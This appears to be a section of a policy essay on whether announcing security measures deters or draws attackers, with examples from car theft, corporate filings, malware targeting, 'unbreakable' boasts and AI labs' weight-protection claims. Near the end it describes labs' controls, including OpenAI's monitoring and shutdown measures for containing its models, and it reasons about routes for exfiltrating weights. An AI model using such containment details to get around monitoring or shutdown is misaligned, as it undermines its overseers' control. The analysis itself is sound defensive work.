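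A lab's announcement can resemble either case. A thief who reads that two people must approve any copying of the weights mostly learns how hard the theft would be. A thief who reads that an unusually capable new model has extra protection also learns which model is worth stealing.

### From parked cars to model weights

A car thief knows what a Windstar is worth before hearing that it has a Lojack. He has no reason to infer from the device that the car is more valuable than it looks, so neither Lojack study could have detected such an inference. The 48% fall in Mexico is therefore evidence of the effect of publicity that changes only p and c, and it could overstate the benefit to a lab whose announcement also raises V.

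Hidden protection worked in American cities partly because chop shops handled so many cars. If 3% of cars have hidden trackers, a chop shop that handles 50 cars has about a 78% chance of getting at least one with a tracker. Someone stealing model weights may make only one attempt. If one of five labs has a hidden tracker and the thief picks a lab at random, the chance of encountering it is 20%. Four of the five labs would need trackers for the thief to face about the same risk as the chop shop. Labs would probably have to adopt hidden defenses together, or convince thieves that most of them had done so, before thieves worried about them as much as chop shops worried about Lojack.

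Tracking is also less useful against someone who steals model weights. The police can return a stolen car, but a thief can copy weights many times before anyone traces them. The risk of arrest might still discourage an employee or a local criminal, but it matters much less to an intelligence officer working from another country.

Distance seems to have limited displacement in Mexico, where the increase in theft was clear only in nearby states, but it won't limit an attacker who works over the internet. The choice of new targets may be more relevant to labs. The Mexican thieves looked for the same car model in a less protected place, and an attacker who wants one lab's AI model may likewise look for another copy of its weights, perhaps at a cloud company or a research partner.

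Criminals in both publicity cases also had good reason to believe what they heard, whereas attackers have no comparable reason to believe a lab's slogan. Ford had installed a Lojack in every car of the models it advertised, and thieves who ignored this risked arrest. The Memphis list came from state records, and the newspaper had nothing to gain from exaggerating how well armed any neighborhood was.

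## Company filings and the breaches that followed

Every year, companies listed on US stock exchanges describe their assets and risks in Form 10-K, an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These reports resemble an AI lab's announcements more than a newspaper's list of gun permits does, because the company chooses the wording and expects investors to read it. Hackers can read it too. Researchers have compared what companies wrote with their later data breaches. But these comparisons are not randomized experiments, so some other factor may explain both what a company wrote and why hackers broke in.

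### Companies that mention trade secrets

In *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) studied whether companies attract hackers by revealing that they have something worth stealing. A trade secret is valuable information that a company protects by keeping it secret, such as Google's search algorithm. No SEC rule requires companies to say whether they have trade secrets, but many do, to impress investors or to have evidence for a later lawsuit. They usually don't say what the secrets are.

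The researchers searched 39,992 annual reports from 2006 to 2014 for "trade secret" and "trade secrecy", and found them in 12,542. They then looked for breaches at the same companies in the following year, mainly in a nonprofit's records, and found 591. The American Accounting Association's press release *Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (2018) reports that companies that mentioned trade secrets were on average about 30% more likely to be breached, after controls for other influences.

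Publicly known breaches were rare, so a 30% increase is small in absolute terms. The table below illustrates the increase, assuming that the controls made no difference and that each breach followed a different report.

| Annual reports | Number | Breaches in the next year | Share followed by a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of trade secrets | 27,450 | About 371 | 1.35% |
| Mention of trade secrets | 12,542 | About 220 | 1.76% |

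On these figures, one extra breach occurs for about every 250 reports that mention trade secrets. Ettredge compared such a breach to a black swan because it is unlikely for any one company but could be disastrous.

The actual unadjusted gap may be smaller than the one in the table. Manufacturers and service companies filed more than 80% of the reports that mentioned trade secrets but suffered only about 40% of the breaches. Financial, insurance and real estate companies filed few of those reports but suffered a third of the breaches. The 30% therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers allowed for differences between companies. *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2018) reports that the 591 breaches came from only 318 companies. A few companies that hackers breached repeatedly could therefore have had a large influence on the result.

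The link was stronger among young companies, those with few employees and those in more competitive industries. Ettredge and his coauthors suggest that such companies' secrets may be worth more, or that thieves can't get them in easier ways, such as hiring away an employee. Ettredge also speculated that young companies focus on growth and have less time and money for security. If so, a mention might attract no more hackers to a young company than to an old one, but more would get into the young one.

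### Whether the mention causes the breach

A company with valuable secrets may attract hackers whether or not its annual report mentions them. Competitors can often guess from a company's products that it has a process worth copying. Ettredge and colleagues tried several methods to separate the effect of mentioning secrets from the effect of having them, and found a link between mentions and breaches with every method.

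The study compared each company with itself in years when it did and did not mention trade secrets, which removes the effect of anything about the company that stays the same. But a company may start mentioning trade secrets in the year it develops its first good one, and hackers may hear of that secret from a product launch rather than from the filing.

They also matched companies that mentioned secrets with similar companies that did not. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, which don't include a secret's value to a thief.

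A third method, called an instrumental variable, relies on a factor that makes a company more likely to mention trade secrets but has no other connection with breaches. Such factors are hard to find because most events that lead a company to mention its secrets also change how much there is to steal.

The 30% could instead understate how much mentioning trade secrets attracts attacks, if the companies that hackers threaten most have fewer secrets to mention. Lattanzio and Ma (2020), in *Corporate Innovation in the Cyber Age*, found that companies more exposed to cyber risk rely less on trade secrets and more on patents.

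A more basic problem is that the researchers counted publicly known breaches, while deterring or attracting attackers changes the number of attempts. A company that stops 97 of 100 attempts has three breaches, the same as one that stops 7 of 10. Companies that care enough about their secrets to mention them may also watch their networks more closely, and so discover breaches that others miss. That alone could produce a link between mentions and breaches, even if the mentions attracted no extra attacks.

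The breaches also included thefts of customer data, such as the 2013 attack on the retailer Target. The researchers point out that confidential customer information can be a trade secret, but someone who wants credit card numbers has little reason to check whether a retailer's annual report mentions trade secrets.

Together, the results are moderate evidence that revealing a valuable asset attracts some attacks. When a little-known manufacturer mentions a secret process, hackers learn of something they didn't know existed. The nearest equivalent for an AI lab would be its first public reference to an unreleased model.

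### Words about defense

The same study also examined defensive language, which is closer to a lab's security claims. To control for differences in security, Ettredge and colleagues counted terms that suggested defense, such as "risk control" and "risk governance", and terms that suggested vulnerability, such as "IT risk" and "security breach". Companies that used more of the vulnerability terms later had significantly more breaches. The results for the defense terms were mixed.

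A mixed result could mean that hackers ignore what companies write about their defenses, or that several effects cancel out. Companies that write about defense may have better defenses, which would reduce breaches. They may also write about it because they have recently had trouble and expect more, in which case the disclosures would be associated with more breaches. Some hackers might avoid these companies, and others might take more interest in them. "Risk governance" is also a poor measure of claims of strong security, since a company whose board reviews cyber risk once a year could use the phrase truthfully.

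Ettredge and colleagues considered deterrence, reasoning that companies might guard their trade secrets so carefully that mentioning them would bring no extra attacks. They called this argument plausible but thought the case for attraction was stronger. Their 30% estimate supports that view for statements about what a company owns, but doesn't show what happens when a company describes how well it protects those things.

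In a doctoral dissertation, Binkley likewise found that companies that expressed vulnerability and a tendency to rely on cyber insurance in their filings were more likely to be breached later. The simplest explanation is that these companies knew they had a problem.

### Companies that describe what they have done

In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) looked at how a much smaller sample of companies wrote about security risks. They found 62 companies whose breaches had been reported in major newspapers or on technology news sites between 1997 and 2008, and randomly picked another 62 with no such coverage. The annual reports of the 124 companies contained 77 statements about security risk.

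Software sorted the statements into four clusters by their wording, and a second program used the clusters to predict which statements came from companies that later had a breach. Its predictions were correct about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing "breach" for every statement.

Companies without a later breach typically used words that described action, such as "prevent", "implement" and "act". Statements from companies with a later breach contained mostly nouns, such as "disaster", "failure" and "loss". For example, a company in the first group might write that it had implemented measures to prevent intrusions, while one in the second might write that a security failure could cause a loss of revenue.

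The wording is less useful for prediction than the 77% accuracy suggests. Wang and colleagues chose a sample in which half the companies had breaches, whereas only about 1.5% of the reports in the trade-secret study preceded one. The program correctly flagged 80% of the breached cases and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. At the same rates, if 150 of 10,000 reports preceded a breach, it would flag about 2,700 reports, and only about 4% of those flags would be correct.

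Chance or other differences between the groups could also explain the result. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors, which tends to overstate the accuracy of a model built from only 77 statements. They took each breached company's report from just before its breach but picked a year at random for the others, so the groups may differ because companies wrote about security differently in different years.

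If the pattern is real, better security can explain it without any deterrence. A company that has implemented strong measures can truthfully say so, and those measures will stop some hackers whether or not they have read the annual report. Wang and colleagues treat the wording as a clue to what managers know. Some managers want credit for precautions they have taken, while others mention a risk mainly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding it. To find evidence of deterrence, researchers would need to compare companies with equally good security but different wording, or count failed attempts.

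When Wang and colleagues added companies that wrote nothing about security risk to their analysis, they found that these companies also tended to have no later breach. This fits poorly with the unraveling argument, in which silence reveals weakness. But the silent companies may have had little that hackers wanted, and an attacker can't assume that about a frontier lab.

Companies also have financial reasons to publicize their security. Havakhor, Rahman and Zhang (2026), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, studied 1,933 public companies from 2006 to 2018 and found that companies could borrow and raise money from shareholders more cheaply after disclosing spending on security. The benefit was larger for companies that had invested more in security. A well-protected lab could therefore gain from publicizing its security even if attackers ignored it. Most companies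 still did not disclose their spending, and Havakhor and colleagues suggest lawsuits as one reason, since people suing a company after a breach could quote its earlier description of its defenses.

### The banks that Zeus attacked

Breach records leave out failed attacks, but malware sometimes carries a list of its intended targets. The operators of Zeus, a program that stole people's bank logins, sent each infected computer a file naming the websites to watch for. *Why Them?*, by Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, analyzed about 11,000 of these files from 2009 to early 2013, which named 2,412 website domains.

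About 15% of the domains received 90% of the attacks. Size mattered mostly for whether a bank was attacked at all. The criminals targeted 48 of the 50 largest US banks, but only 175 of about 6,500 US financial institutions overall. Among the top 50, the average number of separate Zeus networks attacking a bank each week ranged from less than one to 20, and the bank's size explained only about a quarter of the variation.

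Better security at some banks might explain part of the rest, but Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues did not measure the banks' security or what the banks told the public about it. Other causes are just as plausible. Some banks made it easier to move stolen money quickly. Criminals also shared, sold and stole target files on online forums, as Hutchings and Clayton found in *Configuring Zeus*, so a bank could stay in many of the files because it had been in an early one.

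Zeus operators seem to have learned about defenses mainly by testing them. They attacked nearly half of the domains for four weeks or less, which Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues interpret as trial and error, with the criminals testing new targets and dropping unprofitable ones. An attacker who can test a target this easily has little need to read about its security. Stealing model weights takes more preparation, so a thief has more reason to study a lab's public statements first. But if weight thieves only target labs above a certain size, every frontier lab is probably large enough. A lab's publicity could then affect how hard attackers try more than whether they consider the lab at all.

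### The 2023 disclosure rule

In 2023 the SEC began requiring public companies to describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage serious cyber risks, how their boards oversee those risks, and what expertise the responsible managers have. Companies must also report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule prompted a dispute much like the one over labs' announcements. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the rule, warned in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (2023) that the annual descriptions could give criminals "a roadmap on which companies to target and how to attack them". Several business groups made similar objections. The final rule asks for less detail than the first proposal, and according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments Relating to the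 SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, companies may leave out details that would make them more vulnerable.

Peirce's prediction is testable, but the studies of the rule have measured other things:

- Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, examined 3,440 of the new descriptions from 2024. They measured how long, repetitive and specific the texts were, and found that investors and analysts barely reacted to them.
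- Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, found that share prices fell on average after companies reported incidents under the rule, with larger falls at smaller companies.
- A doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), found that the rule made incident reports timelier and more informative.

*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) linked 338 incidents to companies' accounts to find out what the attacks cost, not what attracted them. None of these studies tested whether companies that described their security more fully were attacked more or less often afterwards.

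Comparing incident counts from before and after the rule would not answer the question. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) cites a law firm's count in which companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rule took effect. The rule required companies to report more, so we can infer almost nothing from the increase about whether hackers attacked more.

The timing of the rule allows a better comparison. It applied to fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2023, so a company whose year ends in December had to publish its first description almost a year before one whose year ends in November. If the descriptions guide or deter hackers, attacks on the two groups should have diverged during that year. To see this clearly, researchers would need records of attempted attacks, which companies rarely publish. Even then, the test would cover only the cautious,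 legalistic descriptions in annual reports, which are much more restrained than boasts about strong security.

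## Companies whose security boasts drew attacks

Companies sometimes promise in advertisements, though rarely in annual reports, that nobody can break in. In the best-known case, the software company Oracle told customers in 2001 that hackers could not get into its products, and soon reported ten times as many attacks on its own website. Such cases make boasting look reckless, but they differ a good deal in who attacked, why, and what the victim lost.

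### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In the autumn of 2001, Oracle began advertising a new version of its main product, a database in which organizations keep their records, with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." Oracle was promising both that the software would keep running when a machine failed and that hackers could not get in. That November, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, repeated the claim at Comdex, a computer trade show in Las Vegas. *Oracle Chief Challenges Hackers* (Niccolai, 2001) reported that Ellison admitted this was "a very dangerous thing to say" and that nervous colleagues had asked if he was crazy.

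Ellison also said that attacks on Oracle's website had already risen tenfold, to 1,000 a day. Mark Jarvis, the chief marketing officer, gave larger numbers seven weeks into the campaign, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*. Mary Ann Davidson, who became chief security officer that December, gave a third version in 2003, according to Chapman's *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*.

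| Executive | Date | Weekly count before | Weekly count after | What the executive counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison | November 2001 | About 700 | About 7,000 | "Attacks" |
| Jarvis | December 2001 | 3,000 | 30,000 | "Attacks" |
| Davidson | 2003 | 2,000 | 30,000 | Port scans |

A port scan checks which services a computer offers to the internet. One person with a free program can scan thousands of machines. If most of the 30,000 "attacks" were port scans, few were serious attempts to break in.

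Jarvis did describe more than scanning. He said the attackers were trying to exploit flaws in Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system, while Oracle's site ran on Unix, which didn't have those flaws. This suggests that many of the attackers were unskilled, since a competent one would have found out what the site ran on. Some of the attacks may have come from two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, which spread in the second half of 2001 by attacking Microsoft web servers. Infected machines tried addresses all over the internet without checking what software each site used, so they would have tried Oracle's site whether or not Oracle had advertised.

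Attacks on Oracle probably did increase. Its staff had predicted an increase, and hacking in general was growing too slowly to explain the reported rise. An Oracle advertisement claimed that security incidents had increased tenfold since 1997, which is only about 8% every seven weeks. But the executives had a reason to exaggerate the numbers, because thousands of failed attacks made good publicity. Jarvis called the campaign Oracle's most successful marketing effort.

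In January 2002, Oracle was still saying that every attack on its site had failed (Salkever, 2002, *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*).

Oracle's product fared worse than its website. In December 2001 David Litchfield, a British security researcher, revealed a flaw in Oracle's application server, the software that connects a database to the web. The flaw was a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which excess input spills into memory that should be off limits, and it could have let an outsider take control of the system. Two security companies, PenTest Limited and eEye, then published less severe flaws. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* reported that Litchfield had found at least seven more, which Oracle was still fixing. One of the serious flaws had been in every version of the database since at least 1999. Litchfield knew of no hacker who had used any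 of them.

Litchfield came across these flaws while building a security scanner that his company planned to sell, and he said the slogan didn't bother him. eEye is more likely to have been provoked. Within days of Ellison's speech, Marc Maiffret (2001), eEye's "Chief Hacking Officer", posted an angry reply on a security mailing list about the number of bugs in Oracle's software. But nothing shows that eEye would have left Oracle alone if Ellison had been more modest.

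Davidson defended the slogan by telling critics that "Unbreakable" referred to fourteen independent security evaluations that the database had passed, and to Oracle's general commitment to secure products. Litchfield accepted this explanation, but Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, told The Register that Oracle was lying. Oracle's earlier marketing supports Schneier. According to ITWeb's *Unbreakable Oracle*, an Oracle marketing director had cited the same fourteen evaluations as proof that "hackers will not be able to break in."

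### A Social Security number on a truck

LifeLock, an American company, sold protection against identity theft for about $10 a month. From 2006 its advertisements displayed the real Social Security number of its chief executive, Todd Davis, to show how little a thief could do with it. Americans use these numbers to open accounts and take out loans, so a criminal who knows someone's number can borrow in that person's name.

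Criminals took up the offer, making 87 attempts to use Davis's identity, at least one of them successful, according to an early Associated Press count repeated in ABA Journal's *Dared by LifeLock CEO to Steal SS#, Someone Did; Customers Sue*. By 2010, at least 13 attempts were known to have succeeded, according to Phoenix New Times' *Cracking LifeLock*. Someone in Texas took out a $500 loan, someone in Georgia ran up a phone bill for which a collection agency later sought $2,390, and others left debts with a bank, a power company and a seller of gift baskets. The known sums add up to roughly $5,000, and most of the loss fell on the businesses that had opened the accounts. According to Los Angeles Times' *Identity-protection firm LifeLock is still in trouble with the FTC* (2015), Davis argued that the episode proved LifeLock worked, because many more thieves had tried his Social Security number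 and failed.

In 2010 LifeLock agreed to pay $12 million, more than Davis lost to fraud, to settle false advertising charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 35 states. The FTC said that LifeLock's main safeguard gave no protection against the most common kind of identity theft, the misuse of existing accounts. It also alleged that LifeLock had left customers' data unencrypted while claiming to encrypt it. Yet LifeLock, like Oracle, had reason to think that boasting was good for business, because it had signed up its millionth customer by May 2008 and claimed 1.6 million in 2010.

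Davis did more than boast, however. He published a number that criminals would otherwise have had to steal or buy, so an attempt took almost no money or effort. An AI lab would be doing the equivalent if it posted an employee's password and promised that nobody could use it.

### The firm that claimed to have unmasked Anonymous

In February 2011 Aaron Barr, the head of the security company HBGary Federal, told the *Financial Times* that he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a loose group of activist hackers, and would present his findings at a conference. The story ran on a Saturday. By late Sunday, members of Anonymous had broken into the company's systems, replaced its website and published executives' emails, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), a news site about computer crime.

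The attackers started with minor systems. They used an insecure web server at HBGary Federal to get the login details of Barr, who was an administrator of the email system. They also tricked a network administrator into giving them control of a website belonging to Greg Hoglund, the founder of HBGary, which part-owned HBGary Federal. They obtained 71,802 emails in all, according to ITPro's *Anonymous empire strikes back against HBGary*. Hoglund expected the exposure of internal data to cost HBGary millions of dollars.

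The main motive was revenge, or perhaps self-defense. ITPro's *Anonymous hackers hit FBI collaborator* reported that Anonymous said it attacked after learning that HBGary planned to sell the FBI a document with details of dozens of participants. Barr had boasted about what he could do to the hackers but had made no claim about his own company's security. HBGary is therefore often a weak comparison for labs that praise their own defenses, since the hackers would have had the same grievance if Barr had called his company's security mediocre.

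### The "unhackable" wallet

Bitfi sold a $120 device for storing cryptocurrency. In July 2018 its backer John McAfee, known for antivirus software, called it the "world's first unhackable device" and offered $100,000 to anyone who could hack it (Reisinger 2018, *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet*). Bitfi soon raised the reward to $250,000.

The rules made the prize very hard to win. A contestant had to buy a wallet already loaded with coins and get the coins out of that device. Security researcher Ryan Castellucci pointed out on rya.nc that someone who hijacked the wallet's automatic updates to record what owners typed would win nothing, even though a real thief could use that method. Bitfi also said the prize was not meant to find flaws, since it considered the wallet's security absolute. An unclaimed prize would therefore have been almost no evidence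 of strong security.

Researchers attacked the wallet anyway. Castellucci, who worked without pay, wanted to warn possible buyers and saw the contest as an attempt to discredit people who raised concerns. At the end of August, Castellucci and Saleem Rashid published a video in which they extracted the secret keys from a Bitfi device. Security Affairs reported that the attack could take less than two minutes.

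The main harm was to the wallet's reputation, as nobody is known to have stolen a customer's money this way. Bitfi rejected the researchers' earlier claim of success because they had removed no coins, according to the BBC's *Bitcoin wallet Bitfi withdraws 'unhackable' claim*. After the video, the company dropped the word "unhackable" and closed the contest, but McAfee still insisted that the wallet could not be hacked.

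### Which of these attackers resembles a weight thief

The researchers who attacked Bitfi wanted to disprove its boast publicly. A thief who plans to use a stolen model wants the theft to go unnoticed, because a lab that finds out can close the route, call the police and warn other labs. An intelligence agency also gains nothing by embarrassing the lab. A lab's boast matters to such attackers only if it changes what they believe about the weights or the defenses.

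People who respond to a challenge could still do great damage at a lab. Castellucci and Rashid could demonstrate their attack on their own device without touching anyone else's money. But someone who wanted to prove that a lab's weights were easy to steal might steal them and post the file as proof. A lab that wants to be tested could avoid this by offering a dummy file as the target.

A dismissed employee, or an activist who thinks a lab is doing harm, might plausibly want revenge for how the lab has behaved, but a claim about security adds little to that grievance. HBGary's experience is more relevant to a lab that plans to announce it has exposed a hacking group.

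Profit is the closest of the three motives to that of a typical weight thief, although a competitor or a government would want to use the model more than it would want cash. The people who borrowed in Davis's name were probably after money too, judging by what they got, and the published number was useful to them whatever they thought of the slogan. Profit also draws attackers to companies that few people have heard of. *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) describes how thieves took at least $100 million from owners of the Coldcard, a cryptocurrency wallet with less than 2% of its market. The device generated its secret phrases predictably, and the money to be made from that flaw was enough to attract thieves without a public challenge. Bitfi, which did publicly challenge people to attack its wallet, apparently lost no customers' coins.

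### How much the cases can prove

People remember these companies because their boasts went wrong. If 1,000 companies boast about their security, another 1,000 similar ones keep quiet, and hackers breach 15 in each group, then boasting has made no difference. But journalists will describe the 15 boasters as arrogant companies that got what they deserved, and a reader who collects only those stories will conclude that boasting is dangerous. To learn anything about the effect of boasting, we would need to know how many companies boasted and were not attacked, and no one keeps a list of them.

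The boasts also came with heavy publicity. Oracle was launching a product and putting its name on billboards, and LifeLock advertised constantly. A large campaign makes a company better known to hackers, so even a campaign about low prices might have brought some extra attacks. Oracle's figures are more useful than the other cases because they compare the same website before and after the campaign, but they can't separate the effect of "unbreakable" from the effect of being in the news.

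The number of attacks is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a lab faces 10 serious theft attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, for an expected 0.2 thefts. It then boasts about its security, which draws attempts from 1,000 amateurs a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance. These add 0.001 expected thefts, but if the boast also deters just one serious attacker, it removes 0.02. The lab then faces about a hundred times as many attacks, but its expected thefts fall from 0.2 to 0.181 a year.

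This example leaves out the harm amateurs do even when they fail. The lab's security staff have to sort through the extra alarms, and a skilled intruder may be harder to spot among them. The example also depends on the amateurs having almost no chance of success, which was apparently true of people who tried Windows attacks on a Unix website, but not of those who tried to borrow money with a real Social Security number.

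The four cases establish that the challenge effect exists. Bitfi is the clearest example, because one of the attackers publicly explained what had prompted the work. Oracle's figures suggest that the effect can be large when an attempt requires almost no resources. Under the attack rule, even a small reward, such as a story to tell, makes such an attempt worthwhile. None of the cases shows that a boast led a well-funded attacker to begin a long and expensive operation, which stealing weights from a well-protected lab would probably require.

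### Google's statement about security keys

Google made a strong security claim in 2018 without any reported surge in attacks. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring all of its more than 85,000 staff to log in with a physical security key, a small USB device. An attacker who uses a fake message or website to trick someone into giving away a password, which is called phishing, still can't get into an account that also requires the key.

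Neither KrebsOnSecurity's report nor Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) mentions a rise in attacks, but both appeared too early to detect much of a response, and Google had no particular reason to publish a count later. Oracle's surge is public only because its executives liked to talk about it. The Google case shows that a company can make a strong security claim without being publicly embarrassed, but we can't infer much from it about how many people tried to attack Google.

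In June 2025, attackers stole business names and contact details from a customer database that Google kept with the software company Salesforce, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025). The group responsible typically phoned employees, posed as technical support and talked them into approving a malicious program. It wanted money, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) lists Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas among the campaign's other victims. There is no sign that Google's 2018 statement had anything to do with the theft. The theft also doesn't contradict the statement, because Google had claimed only that nobody had taken over its employees' accounts.

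Google's wording may have helped. The company described what had happened over a stated period and named the measure responsible, without claiming that an attack was impossible or inviting anyone to try. Disproving that statement would have required showing that an employee had lost an account during that period, whereas a single hack of any kind disproves "unhackable". The statement also gave phishers a practical reason to try something else. But one case can't show that the wording made the difference, and Google was already such an obvious target that a sentence in a news story may have changed nothing.

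### Advice against boasting, and the case for provocation

Many practitioners think boasting is a mistake. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* reported that Mike Rasmussen, an analyst who followed the Oracle campaign, warned companies against public security challenges because a fair number embarrass the company. Even Davidson told Salkever that calling software unbreakable was like having "a big bull's-eye" on it.

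Nieto (2015), in *Navigating The Slippery Slope Of Public Security Disclosure*, advised security chiefs not to "paint a target" on their companies, arguing that many hackers are childish and treat bragging as a dare. His only evidence is an anecdote in which an executive announced that he had hired a hacker who had recently bragged about winning a contest, and the new employee's name alone prompted an attack. But Nieto, who worked for a company that sells secure email, also thought that a visible show of strength deters attackers, as the guards around a US president do, if companies leave out the details. For example, a company might say that it regularly tests its defenses but not which tests it runs, because a list would show hackers what it had failed to test.

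Following this advice probably won't provoke anyone, but it may not deter anyone either, because a company with weak security could make the same vague statement. The president's guards, by contrast, are convincing because people can see them.

Other critics objected more to the exaggeration than to the publicity. Munro (2018), in *"Unhackable" Bitfi crypto wallet*, wrote that the word "unhackable" was bound to attract security researchers, but that claiming to be more secure than other wallets would have been fair enough. David Dittrich, a security engineer at the University of Washington, told The Register that he would rather Oracle boasted about its programmers or auditing. Such claims give hackers less to disprove, and outsiders can check some of them.

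The best argument for provocation is that it improves security. Davidson said the slogan gave Oracle "something to live up to", since no team wanted to be the one that made it false. She said Oracle enforced its coding standards more strictly, including through a compulsory checklist of the 15 mistakes that most often cause trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims* reports that Bitfi hired a security manager to confirm the flaws that researchers had found. Thieves might have found those flaws first if the researchers had not looked for them.

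Schneier made a similar point in 2015, after Davidson published a blog post attacking outsiders who searched Oracle's products for flaws. Oracle withdrew the post within about a day, according to The Register's *Oracle pulls CSO's BONKERS anti-bug bounty and infosec rant* (2015). Schneier argued in *Oracle CSO Rant Against Security Experts*, on Schneier on Security, that governments and criminals would keep finding flaws whether or not researchers did, and would exploit them without telling anyone.

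That is a good argument for outside testing, but a company can get it without boasting, by paying for reported flaws and setting fair rules. In 2026, OpenAI paid $6,500 to testers who had reached one of its internal code repositories, according to *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026). Provocation also suits products better than labs. Anyone could buy a Bitfi wallet and take it apart at home, and Litchfield could study Oracle's software on his own machines. A lab's weights are on servers inside its network, which researchers can't legally test without permission. A boast that doesn't come with permission would mostly attract people willing to break the law, and they are the least likely to report what they find.

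## What AI labs have announced and what attacks followed

Most AI labs name some of their defenses, and a few name the attackers they expect to stop. They seldom call their weights impossible to steal, so their claims are closer to Google's statement about security keys than to Oracle's slogan.

### What the labs have claimed

Anthropic made one of the most detailed security claims in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that the security half of the standard covers and those it leaves out.

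| Kind of attacker | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without a state behind them | Activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies | About ten groups with a state's resources or backing |
| States | Broad attacks that don't single out Anthropic | Operations aimed at Anthropic in particular |
| Insiders | Employees with basic means | Sophisticated insiders and those a state has compromised |

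Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that Opus 4 would not make them much more dangerous. That is a reason to worry less about what a state would do with a stolen copy, but it doesn't make the state less likely to steal one, since the state may want to avoid the cost of building its own.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls and described several. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Company computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also mentioned honeypots without saying where they are. The Tularosa results suggest that revealing their existence is fairly safe. The company said 5.2% of its staff worked on security. Paying those people is expensive, so the figure would be a good signal if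 outsiders could check it.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying two terabytes of weights would take a thief about four and a half hours at a gigabit a second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits a second. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become tight enough "over time". A careful reader in May 2025 could tell from this that the limits were not yet tight enough, and might also start to consider routes that avoid the network, such as carrying out a disk.

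In its announcement, Anthropic also advertised the model, saying that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests and that some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. This probably gave thieves little extra reason to want the weights, because Opus 4 went on sale at the same time and anyone could try it. The same claims about an unreleased model would have been more useful to thieves.

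Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) states in a single sentence that Gemini 2.5 was aligned with RAND SL2. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, so the claim is modest, which probably makes it easier to believe.

Google has since raised its recommended standard to "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). This level adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a round-the-clock response team. Google says it follows RAND's goals and principles for each level, not RAND's list of concrete measures, so outsiders can't assume that Google has taken the measures RAND's study lists for SL2.

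An attacker could also work out a model's abilities from its security level, because Google states in the framework which abilities call for which level.

| Recommended level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 2+ | Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, add to severe harm from cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale |
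| 3 | Speed up AI development well beyond its historical pace |
| 4 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

If Google announced that it had moved one model to level 3, a spy could reasonably suspect that the model was speeding up AI research. A state trying to catch up would want that model most. The spy could be wrong, because Google says its security may exceed the recommended minimum, and it may also accept a lower level if similar models elsewhere have weaker protection. Still, a lab that publishes such a table and then announces a change of level for a single model reveals a lot about that model.

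OpenAI's latest large announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, came out on November 18, 2026, and mainly covers containing models and preventing their misuse. OpenAI said it now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It trains its frontier models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Some of this should also hinder thieves, who can't easily reach a machine with no outside connection.

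xAI made a bolder claim in August 2025. It said its security was enough to keep its critical model information from "a motivated non-state actor". The quotation comes from AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, on a website that grades AI companies' safety practices. On the day xAI made the claim, a news report revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. The conversations were not weights, but the coincidence can't have helped anyone believe the claim.

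Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it had no need to protect them from theft. A security claim from Meta would matter only for models whose weights it doesn't release.

### Naming the attackers a lab can't stop

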